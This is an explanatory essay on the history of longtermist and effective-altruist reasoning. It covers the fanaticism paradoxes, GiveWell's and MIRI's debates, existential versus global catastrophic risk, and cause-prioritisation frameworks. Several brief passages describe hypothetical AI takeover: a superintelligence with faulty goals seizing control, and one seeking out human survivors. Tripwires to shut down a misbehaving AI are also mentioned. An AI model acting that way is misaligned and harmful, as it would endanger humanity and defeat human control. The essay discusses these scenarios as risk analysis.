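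Beckstead's argument hardly changes if the limit lies hundreds of trillions of years away. But if nothing after the first 100 million years adds any value, a 1% chance of lasting that long is worth a million expected years, and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk adds one year instead of 10,000. Beckstead agreed that an early limit could greatly reduce the value of the far future. His cases are a reason to doubt that there is any limit, but they provide little evidence of where it would fall if there is one.

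### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Beckstead himself raised the dissertation's most serious problem. He imagines a dying person with a ticket that gives one more year of happy life with probability 0.9999, and otherwise nothing. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.9999², or about 0.9998. Next he offers 100 years with a probability of about 0.9997, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only one part in 10,000, so each looks like an excellent deal.

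After 100,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10^100,000 years, but the chance that it works is about one in 22,000. The person has traded near-certainty of a good outcome for near-certain death. (Beckstead wrote that 10,000 exchanges would bring the chance down to about one in 20,000. It would actually still be about 37%, but more exchanges produce the same paradox.)

There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead thought all of them were bad:

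- A "reckless" theory accepts every exchange, and so prefers a minute chance of something enormous to a near-certainty of something excellent.
- A "timid" theory refuses at some point, although the next ticket offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk.
- A non-transitive theory approves each exchange but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It has to give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

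Period Independence puts no upper limit on how good history can be, because there could always be more good centuries. Combined with expected value, it therefore leads to recklessness, which in turn leads to what Beckstead called fanaticism. Suppose somebody would give up any fixed number of happy years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much larger number. Living happily for ever is better than living for that larger number of years, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily for ever must also be better than the fixed number. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero. On this view, even a housing programme would be good mainly because it might eventually lead to something infinitely valuable.

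A timid theory avoids this by limiting how good outcomes can be, but it has strange results too. For example, one coin toss might give 10 trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, while another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10 trillion years is already close to the limit, a timid person must choose the first toss just to avoid the risk of an extra hour of misery.

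Beckstead had no solution. He proposed that people keep using principles they know to be inconsistent, but use them "tastefully", as physicists used Niels Bohr's inconsistent model of the atom until they had a better one. He thought people should follow his four assumptions for finite outcomes. They should also generally assume that helping future generations to thrive is the best way to pursue infinite goods, and switch to a timid theory if that assumption fails. This is a sensible way to carry on with an unsolved problem, but Beckstead had no precise rule for deciding which cases are too extreme for his assumptions, so a sceptic can say that existential risk is one of them.

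### Later work on fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas developed this chapter into a journal article, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, so the difficulty isn't limited to people who care about the far future. The meaning of "fanaticism" has since changed slightly. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it without mentioning infinity, as the view that however good an outcome is, another would be so much better that even a minute chance of it is worth more. That is close to what Beckstead called recklessness.

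*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that people should accept fanaticism because rejecting it is worse. One of its arguments uses a sequence of probabilities that falls in very small steps from certainty to almost zero. According to a *Summary* of the paper, anyone who rejects fanaticism must at some point judge a minuscule good at one probability better than an astronomical good at a slightly lower probability. Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism can make the right choice today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Beckstead's asteroid case raised the same worry.

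Being unsure about ethics doesn't easily solve the problem of fanaticism. Beckstead showed that if someone gives even a little credence to a fanatical theory and weighs theories by expected value, that theory will tend to dominate. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) confirms that maximising expected value across moral theories has this problem, but finds that other rules do better. Choosing the option with the highest median score across theories avoids it completely, because a theory with little credence can't move the median far, however extreme its scores are.

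Some philosophers have looked for a limit on which long shots people must accept. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) replaces expected value with a weaker requirement, that people choose an option if it gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Because people are very uncertain how much value the universe already contains, this requirement can still oblige them to take long shots with probabilities as low as perhaps one in a billion. They may be free to refuse when the probability is closer to one in 10^30.

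In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen instead argues that the far future can still matter even if people ignore very small probabilities, according to a summary of the paper. Much then depends on whether the relevant probability is for humanity as a whole or for one person. Beckstead thought humanity could collectively achieve his one-in-a-million reduction, but the chance that any single donor makes the difference is far smaller.

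## How did early effective altruists come to treat the far future as a cause?

Bostrom's argument began to reach donors around the time GiveWell opened. In June 2007, a stock market speculator who wrote the Bayesian Investor Blog read Bostrom's 2003 paper as advice on giving and concluded that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing human extinction.

GiveWell soon heard much the same from its own readers. By 2010, several had asked Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small nonprofit that wanted to reduce the risks of AI far more capable than people. Many of its supporters gathered on Less Wrong, a discussion site known for the "Sequences", a long series of essays on rationality by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried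 enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

In the comments, Karnofsky worried that donors who funded the existing projects on existential risk might be falling for "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people unless paid a few dollars. However unlikely the threat is, paying has the higher expected value if the number of victims is large enough.

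Beckstead, who had not yet finished his dissertation, replied that a voter in a swing state might have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting in an important election isn't a mugging. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly reduce existential risk by one in a billion. Karnofsky answered that he didn't object to low probabilities as such. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he objected to acting on a story whose probability he had no way to estimate. Beckstead then argued that people may be confident that a probability exceeds some low threshold even if they can't name an exact figure. Karnofsky said he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold.

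### The Bayesian adjustment

A year later Karnofsky turned this objection into a mathematical argument. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that a rough estimate should count for less than a well-supported one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

He began with an example of two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same method would lower the first restaurant to (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97 stars and the second only to about 4.70.

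The imaginary reviews work as a "prior", meaning what somebody would expect before seeing the particular evidence. Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, an informal scientific adviser to GiveWell who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a more general version. Suppose experience suggests that the value of actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates that a particular action is worth X, with a standard error of s. Weighting the prior and the estimate by how precise each one is gives:

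adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 comes down to 5. With an error of 10, it comes down to about 0.1. If the error is always as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²), so bigger claims end up being worth less. Karnofsky contrasted this with a common reply, that even a 99.99% chance of being wrong leaves 0.01% of an enormous number:

| Claimed value | 0.01% of the claim | Value after the Bayesian adjustment |
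|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The result depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 10,000 practically impossible before anybody looks at the evidence, so using it assumes much of what Karnofsky wanted to show. Ord objected that this kind of curve was wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky thought it was a reasonable approximation, and said that most of his argument didn't depend on it. He also trusted his intuitions more than the formula. The formula is best taken as illustrating why weak evidence for a huge benefit shouldn't automatically outweigh strong evidence for a moderate one.

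Karnofsky's criticism extended beyond the far future. His first example came from MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, who had used published cost estimates to defend a deworming charity on behalf of Giving What We Can. Ord replied that the group did adjust such estimates informally. Amodei doubted that he would ever face a real choice between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty. He thought the best protection against future threats was to help build a politically, economically and socially healthy world.

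### The 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. Its staff thought that somebody might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years, and that this AI would reshape the world to suit its goals. They wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" goals, which match what people want, before that happened. Karnofsky had three main objections:

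- Even a theory that 100 highly qualified people had checked would probably contain a mistake. If somebody relied on it to launch an all-powerful AI without experiments, he put the chance of disaster above 90%.
- The institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would carry out the plan itself. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, which he thought much safer.
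- The institute's scenario required many particular things to happen. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

The third objection continued an argument from the year before. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed what research could usefully be done so early. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down a misbehaving AI, but admitted that nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky said this uncertainty was exactly his difficulty.

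He also doubted the institute's competence. It had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, largely accepted the organisational complaints. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

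Yudkowsky disagreed with the argument about tools because he thought a safe tool was not much easier to design than a safe agent. A systems administrator added that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question, then gave them the power to act once their answers were reliable. AI developers have since done much the same, so Karnofsky's expectation that AI would remain a tool by default has not held up well.

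Karnofsky had rejected one charity and the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify funding it, but in the same post he called reducing the risk of human extinction a "relatively high-potential cause". He said it was on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund set aside for later grants.

### Do ordinary good works help the far future?

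Karnofsky had another reason for not choosing between present and future people. He wrote in GiveWell's *Deep value judgments and worldview characteristics* (April 2013) that economic development and "human empowerment" were likely to be good for humanity's future by default. GiveWell's staff had not agreed on whether creating a new life is good, but Karnofsky did not consider future lives less valuable in themselves.

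Karnofsky called the indirect benefits "flow-through effects", which are much the same as Beckstead's ripple effects. GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013) argues that they are mostly good, citing the improvement in nearly every measure of living standards since the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had done less empirical research on this than he would have liked. In another post that May, GiveWell (2013) named global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of unprecedented worldwide damage, as the most worrying reason to doubt that flow-through effects are mostly good.

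Karnofsky gave an example of how indirect effects could change a donor's priorities. In it, donors have a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, or a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on X saves an expected 100 lives and working on Y saves an expected 1,000. But each person saved has a 1% chance of later trying to solve the remaining problem, with the same odds as the donors. If the donors solve X, about ten of the 1,000 survivors will try to solve Y, and together they have about a 1% chance of success.

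Karnofsky concluded that working on X was about ten times better than working on Y, but he seems to have forgotten that the donors have only a 10% chance of solving X. The indirect benefit of working on X is therefore 10% × 1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. Adding the direct benefit of 100 lives gives a total of 1,100, compared with about 1,001 for Y. The indirect effects make up the whole difference between the two problems, but they leave X only about 10% better.

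Beckstead thought the example worked only because Y was so much larger than X and could be solved all at once. He argued that a project that does ten times as much direct good should usually have about ten times the indirect effects. He also doubted that bed nets would do more about asteroids than asteroid tracking would. Ord objected more simply that showing indirect effects are good falls far short of showing they are large.

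### The people who carried the argument

By this time some of the same people were working on both charity and the far future. On 15 August 2013, Beckstead lectured online about his dissertation. According to GCRI's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, he presented it as an answer to effective altruism's question of how to make the most positive impact. The audience included Christian Tarsney, then a doctoral student, who later co-wrote *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

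Four days later, Beckstead joined a recorded call with Karnofsky. The transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), shows how closely the groups were connected. Robert Wiblin spoke for Giving What We Can. Beckstead belonged to both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Carl Shulman belonged to both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an essay calling for more research on the long-run effects of different causes.

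The others wanted GiveWell to do some of this research. For example, Wiblin suggested that it spend less effort measuring exactly how many infant deaths bed nets prevent, and more studying how lower infant mortality might affect a country in 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were very important, but he didn't expect the answers to be reliable enough to rule a cause in or out. He preferred to ask experts about many causes first and find out which ones other donors had neglected.

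He also drew a different lesson from the astronomical waste argument. He said that settling space had become a realistic prospect mostly through work that nobody had aimed at that goal. This is a fair point about the past, but it gives little guidance on dangers that earlier generations never faced.

### The 2014 email exchange

Early in 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser tried to work out by email why they still disagreed. Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the far future. He recalled that MIRI supporters had kept asking him how likely people were to settle space, and how much that would be worth. Whatever he answered, they would conclude that he didn't care about future people, that he gave space settlement an absurdly low probability, or that he thought bed nets were the best way to bring it about.

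He rejected all three. He valued future people as much as present ones, though he wasn't sure that creating a person was as good as saving one. He had "no clue" about the probability of settling space. He had studied poverty in Africa and could see how to do a lot of good there, but he couldn't see how to do the same for the far future. Given what he knew, he thought it more rational to give to Africa.

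Yudkowsky found it "wildly unreasonable" to think that the charity saving the most lives per dollar in the short term would also happen to do the most for the far future. He accepted that the best charity for the far future might not be MIRI, and might be run by people who had never heard of existential risk. But he was sure it wasn't the Against Malaria Foundation, the bed-net charity GiveWell recommended.

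Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed it was. He meant that people who understand one way of helping but not another should use the one they understand until they learn more. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would help Africa most, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend it working as a dentist. Yudkowsky called this position "vastly more reasonable" and asked Karnofsky to state the difference more clearly in future.

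The analogy is weaker for donors than for dentists, because donors can give money to people who understand a problem better than they do, whereas a dentist can't give his skills to an expert on Africa. Donors must still decide whom to trust, and Karnofsky thought much of the disagreement was about this. He compared MIRI's case to a get-rich-quick scheme, which a sensible person may reject without finding the flaw. He thought reading the Sequences was not enough to justify a donation, and that MIRI should have won over more experts by then if its arguments were right. Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI had given outsiders too little reason to believe it.

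Yudkowsky warned that doubt can also do harm. In 2009, he had suspected that economists understood the economy too poorly for their rescue plans to do any good. He now believed that if the US government and the Federal Reserve had acted on such doubts, they would have caused another Great Depression. Karnofsky answered that the Federal Reserve was the institution best placed to know what to do, and that if Yudkowsky had been put in charge of it in 2009, he should have handed it straight back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

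As this reply shows, Karnofsky's claim justified giving to malaria charities only while a donor was ignorant of the alternatives, and he was already studying them. He told the other two that they were probably "onto something important" and that he expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like a bed-net charity.

### Beckstead's reply

In a conversation later that year, Beckstead told Karnofsky that the case for the far future rested on weaker moral premises than the emails suggested. It did not require believing that creating a life is as good as saving one. For example, if badly managed climate change made the future 1% worse for ever, the loss could outweigh any short-term concern, even if the number of future people stayed the same.

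Karnofsky thought this favoured broad improvements, perhaps including bed nets, over work to prevent extinction. Yudkowsky asked how bed nets would make the long-term future 1% better. Karnofsky suggested that a slightly better world might handle a great technological transition slightly better, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

Karnofsky also doubted that astronomical numbers were needed. He suggested valuing the prevention of extinction as highly as saving about five times the world's population, and thought this would usually lead to the same decisions. Beckstead first replied that on this valuation, shelters to help humanity survive a disaster would obviously be a waste of money, but he withdrew the claim after doing the calculation. With ten billion people, preventing extinction would be worth 50 billion lives. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a $1 billion shelter removes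 a thousandth of that risk, building it is equivalent to saving 50 billion × 0.01 × 0.001 = 500,000 lives, at $2,000 per life. Beckstead still doubted that real shelters would work that well. If they did, a donor could have good reason to build one without accepting Bostrom's figures.

They still disagreed about method. Karnofsky favoured what he called "cluster thinking", which meant combining models with other considerations and limiting how much any single model could affect a decision. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* justifies this by arguing that people should hesitate more when they are less certain of the reasoning behind an action. Beckstead pointed out that choices imply probabilities. Someone who bets against Apple's shares is implicitly assuming that a hugely successful new product is fairly unlikely, even if they never estimated its chances.

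### A place on the agenda

By the time of these conversations, the far future was already an established cause. Muehlhauser had listed it among the movement's four focus areas in July 2013, while he was running MIRI. GiveWell was also studying some of the same dangers. At a January 2014 meeting, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky said that half of GiveWell's shallow investigations concerned global catastrophic risks.

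GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (July 2014) called the idea that most of the people we can help have not been born yet "popular" among effective altruists. Karnofsky distinguished this idea from the belief that reducing existential risk should come first, which only sometimes accompanied it. In a passage that Open Philanthropy also published, he wrote that he saw "no obvious analytical flaw" in Bostrom's argument and gave it some weight, but distrusted its reliance on specific predictions about the distant future.

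Muehlhauser had predicted in the emails that after 1,000 hours of studying global catastrophic risks, Karnofsky would agree with MIRI that biosecurity and AI mattered more than asteroids, climate change or nuclear weapons. By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI.

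## Why did some speak of existential risk and others of global catastrophic risk?

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute spoke of existential risk, while GiveWell's Karnofsky preferred "global catastrophic risk" and saw little point in a sharp distinction between the two. The argument between GiveWell and MIRI was partly a misunderstanding about words and partly a disagreement about whether civilisation would recover from a disaster that left survivors. The answer to that question affects how AI ranks against other dangers.

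### Bostrom's definition

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster meets this definition only if the loss is permanent, however many people die. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that stopped all progress for ever would be an existential disaster even if nobody died.

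He divided existential risks into four classes:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. An engineered virus might do this.
- In a *crunch*, people survive but never develop far beyond their present abilities. For example, civilisation might collapse after using up the coal and oil that are easy to reach, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild it.
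- In a *shriek*, an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because a superintelligence with faulty goals has taken over.
- In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value, for example through evolutionary competition.

Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. In his rough ranking of bangs by likelihood, badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just ahead of engineered diseases, and runaway global warming came last. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

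### How large is a global catastrophe?

"Global catastrophic risk" has never had one agreed meaning. Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it for a worldwide catastrophe that threatens to reverse, halt or substantially slow the rise in living standards. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) used it for risks that could change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction.

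For that investigation, GiveWell's staff consulted Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Carl Shulman. Shulman told them that some people stretched the term "global catastrophic risk" to include financial crises, while stricter definitions required the death of a large part of humanity or the disruption of industrial civilisation. Baum said that some definitions included the Second World War. He added that "existential risk" was ambiguous too, because some people used it only for extinction.

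Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, avoided both terms for this reason. He called a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people a "level 1 event" and one that kills everybody a "level 2 event". Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* describes grants meant to prevent events that endanger billions of people, and treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. The Second World War killed 40 to 85 million people, fewer than either figure.

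### The meeting of 16 January 2014

The fullest record of the disagreement is the transcript of a meeting between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014). Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment. It stayed flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. For the sake of argument, he accepted that settling space would be enormously valuable, so the curve had to keep climbing.

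He then drew the curve falling back down. He thought a disaster that caused this should be about as frightening as extinction, because the rise had been brief and nobody fully understood it. The rise might depend on habits of cooperation or a scientific culture that people could lose. Since nobody could reliably tell which disasters would have permanent effects, he thought a sharp line between the two kinds of risk was falsely precise.

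Yudkowsky answered by comparing expected losses. If all the galaxies people might settle are worth 1, a disaster with a 90% chance of preventing their settlement has an expected loss of 0.9, and one with a 1% chance has an expected loss of 0.01, so the first is 90 times as bad.

Karnofsky agreed with the calculation but doubted that the risks people actually faced differed so much. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, and in each, global catastrophe filled nearly the whole pie and existential risk was a tiny slice. Yudkowsky did not object to either chart. He thought climate change could cause extinction only through something fairly exotic, such as a war with worse weapons or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

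They had also been using the same words differently. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky had taken "existential risk" to mean events that would kill everyone more or less immediately. The other two meant anything that left humanity drastically short of its potential, which is how Bostrom had defined it. (Both sides called a permanent collapse a "whimper", though it was a "crunch" in Bostrom's paper.)

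After clearing this up, they still disagreed about AI. Yudkowsky expected both the main dangers and the route to the stars to involve something unlike anything happening today, such as AI that improves itself. He imagined a world that had ended malaria and grown rich everywhere, until an AI turned the Earth overnight into something of little value. Karnofsky also expected human-level AI at some point, but thought it was overwhelmingly likely to be good. He compared progress to a giant wave that people should help push, and said MIRI was worried about one fish in it.

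Their views of AI affected what they thought of economic growth. Karnofsky expected a richer and more peaceful world to handle emergencies better. Muehlhauser feared that growth would speed up AI development more than safety research, because many teams could build AI in parallel while safety research had to proceed step by step. When Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of AI explained the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible.

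Muehlhauser thought AI was different. In a passage that Beckstead quotes, he had argued that people in bunkers with stores of food could survive a nuclear war or a terrible virus, but that a superintelligence could seek out the survivors. If he was right, a pie chart for AI would be mostly existential risk.

### How the label changes the ranking

A made-up example shows why the choice of term matters. Suppose that over the next century pandemics have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, climate change a 5% chance and AI a 2% chance. Everyone dies in 1% of the pandemic catastrophes, 0.1% of the climate ones and 50% of the AI ones. The rest leave survivors, who may or may not rebuild.

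| Risk | Any global catastrophe | Extinction | Permanent loss if survivors fail to recover 1% of the time | Permanent loss if they fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Climate change | 5% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| AI | 2% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

For pandemics, the last figure is 10% × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 2.1%.

A donor who wants to prevent global catastrophes would put pandemics first and AI last, while one who wants to prevent extinction would put AI first and climate change last. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers permanent collapse, so a donor who follows it must estimate how often survivors would fail to recover. On these figures, AI comes first if they fail less than about 10% of the time; otherwise pandemics do. An AI catastrophe is about 25 times as likely as a pandemic catastrophe to be permanent if survivors fail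 to recover 1% of the time, but only about three times as likely if they fail 20% of the time.

There is little evidence about recovery from a global catastrophe. Beckstead noted that the two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the period of rapid progress. The historians he consulted disagreed about whether industrialisation was inevitable. David Christian thought some very general aspects of it were, while Joel Mokyr thought it required an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe. Beckstead compared humanity to someone tending a sapling without knowing how saplings work, who can't be sure it would still become a great tree after losing 40% of its branches.

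He guessed that civilisation would probably recover from a level 1 event. But such events were so much more likely than extinction that he thought they posed a roughly comparable total danger to the long-term future. He therefore recommended working on both, with AI as the possible exception. He also thought a catastrophe could make AI more dangerous, if an authoritarian regime in a violent world ended up developing it.

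Beckstead made clear that his comparison was a guess. Anyone who works only on preventing extinction is also guessing, because they must assume that recovery from any lesser catastrophe is nearly certain.

### The risks GiveWell considered

In May 2013, Karnofsky listed seven possible catastrophes: more powerful technology in wars, terrorism and accidents; a natural pandemic; climate change; stagnating innovation; a shortage of some vital resource; an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare; and an oppressive government that controls much of the world. AI appeared only as an example of dangerous technology, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. He thought it quite unlikely that any of the seven would cause human extinction in the next hundred years.

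A year later GiveWell's staff had a shortlist. Alexander Berger argued in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014) that natural risks were probably smaller than man-made ones. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. He acknowledged that this argument is weakened because only a surviving species can look back on its record.

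Berger also considered who was already paying for what. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, but he knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than a few million. He ranked three candidates:

1. Biosecurity, which covers pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous research.
2. Research on geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention to cool the planet, and on how to govern it.
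3. AI, about which he was much less sure. He was inclined to defer to the AI researchers, most of whom did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems.

Karnofsky added a note saying he thought AI was substantially more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify some work even if it was fairly unlikely to make a difference.

Early in 2015, Open Philanthropy's highest priority in this area was to hire somebody for biosecurity. AI was in the next group, with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that addressed several risks at once. A Future of Life Institute conference and the open letter that followed had convinced the staff that many relevant experts took the dangers of AI seriously. But Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on the subject, and the staff didn't know how much more funding it needed. AI became a major priority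 in 2016, even though Open Philanthropy worked under the heading of global catastrophic risk.

### Moving away from "longtermism"

Open Philanthropy later named this part of its work "Longtermism", after the philosophical view that got its name in 2017. Some people who shared its priorities thought the word made those priorities harder to explain. In April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that AI might kill people then under 50, so there was no need to begin with the moral value of people in the year 30,000. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse was worth as much as saving 7,000 people alive today, which GiveWell's charities could do for about $30 million. He thought somebody with $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

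Alexander wanted to talk about "existential risk" instead. MacAskill replied that "global catastrophic risk" had done better than "existential risk" with the public in message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities. Later evidence also gives some reason to doubt that the threat of death is the most persuasive message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

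Zabel (2023), who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community building, made a similar case to Alexander's in *EA and Longtermism*. She worried that talk of effective altruism and longtermism put off capable people who found it too philosophical but might gladly work on an imminent danger. She acknowledged as a strong objection that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through effective altruism.

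*Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) listed several name changes from roughly the six months before November 2023. Zabel's team had become "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations. He also objected that the label "global catastrophic risks" hid Parfit's distinction between killing 99% of people and killing everyone, and left out efforts to make a surviving civilisation better.

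Some of the people involved disputed his account of the motive. A researcher at Giving What We Can said the organisation had changed its label to include donors who cared about the same risks for different reasons. Zabel pointed out that she had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, and said she had come to favour the new term more because she increasingly believed that powerful AI might arrive soon. An AI safety researcher said she was not a longtermist, so the broader label described the people doing the work more accurately.

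Open Philanthropy gives two reasons for renaming the whole portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". The risks could threaten many people in the near future, and the name better matches "Global Health and Wellbeing", its other main portfolio. Open Philanthropy doesn't list bad publicity as a reason. It could still have been a motive, but Zabel's earlier draft is evidence that it wasn't the only one.

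Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" would become "Navigating Transformative AI" to reflect the programme's full scope, although the vast majority of the programme's funding still went towards reducing catastrophic risks. After the organisation became Coefficient Giving, it turned its focus areas into funds, as *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* explains. As of 2026, it has a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund and a separate Navigating Transformative AI Fund.

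## How does the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework work, and why did it favour AI risk?

When Berger ranked global catastrophic risks in 2014, he considered who was already paying to prevent each one as well as how bad it could be. GiveWell's staff had begun developing this way of choosing causes two years earlier. GiveWell's *Strategic cause selection* (2012) observed that most large foundations choose their causes "from the heart" and ask critical questions only afterwards. The staff guessed that the choice of cause explains most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do.

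They looked for a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, and for people too poor or powerless to close that gap themselves. They also preferred causes with few strong philanthropists, as long as those few were getting good results. These last two preferences can conflict, as in global health, where the Gates Foundation's presence was a reason to stay away but its success would be a reason to join in.

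A year later, in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) put the idea more compactly, saying he wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. Importance, or scale, is how much good solving a problem would do. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress extra resources would make.

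Comparing cancer with tuberculosis shows why the framework considers neglectedness as well as importance. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding. Cancer research therefore receives about 12 times as much funding per death.

### The formula

Karnofsky's criteria had no numbers attached. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt arrived at a numerical version while trying to estimate the value of an extra dollar of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. His formula was kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the amount people have already spent, and k depends on the chance of success. He noticed that B, z and k matched scale, neglectedness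 and tractability, and took this as some evidence for the informal version.

He applied a simplified form of the model to nuclear fusion. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is so far. An extra dollar is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or about $22.

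80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* presents the version that became standard, as a product of three ratios:

- Scale = good done / share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

"Share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel because each appears once on the top of a fraction and once on the bottom, leaving good done per extra dollar. In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt called this step mathematically trivial, but thought the separate pieces were easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

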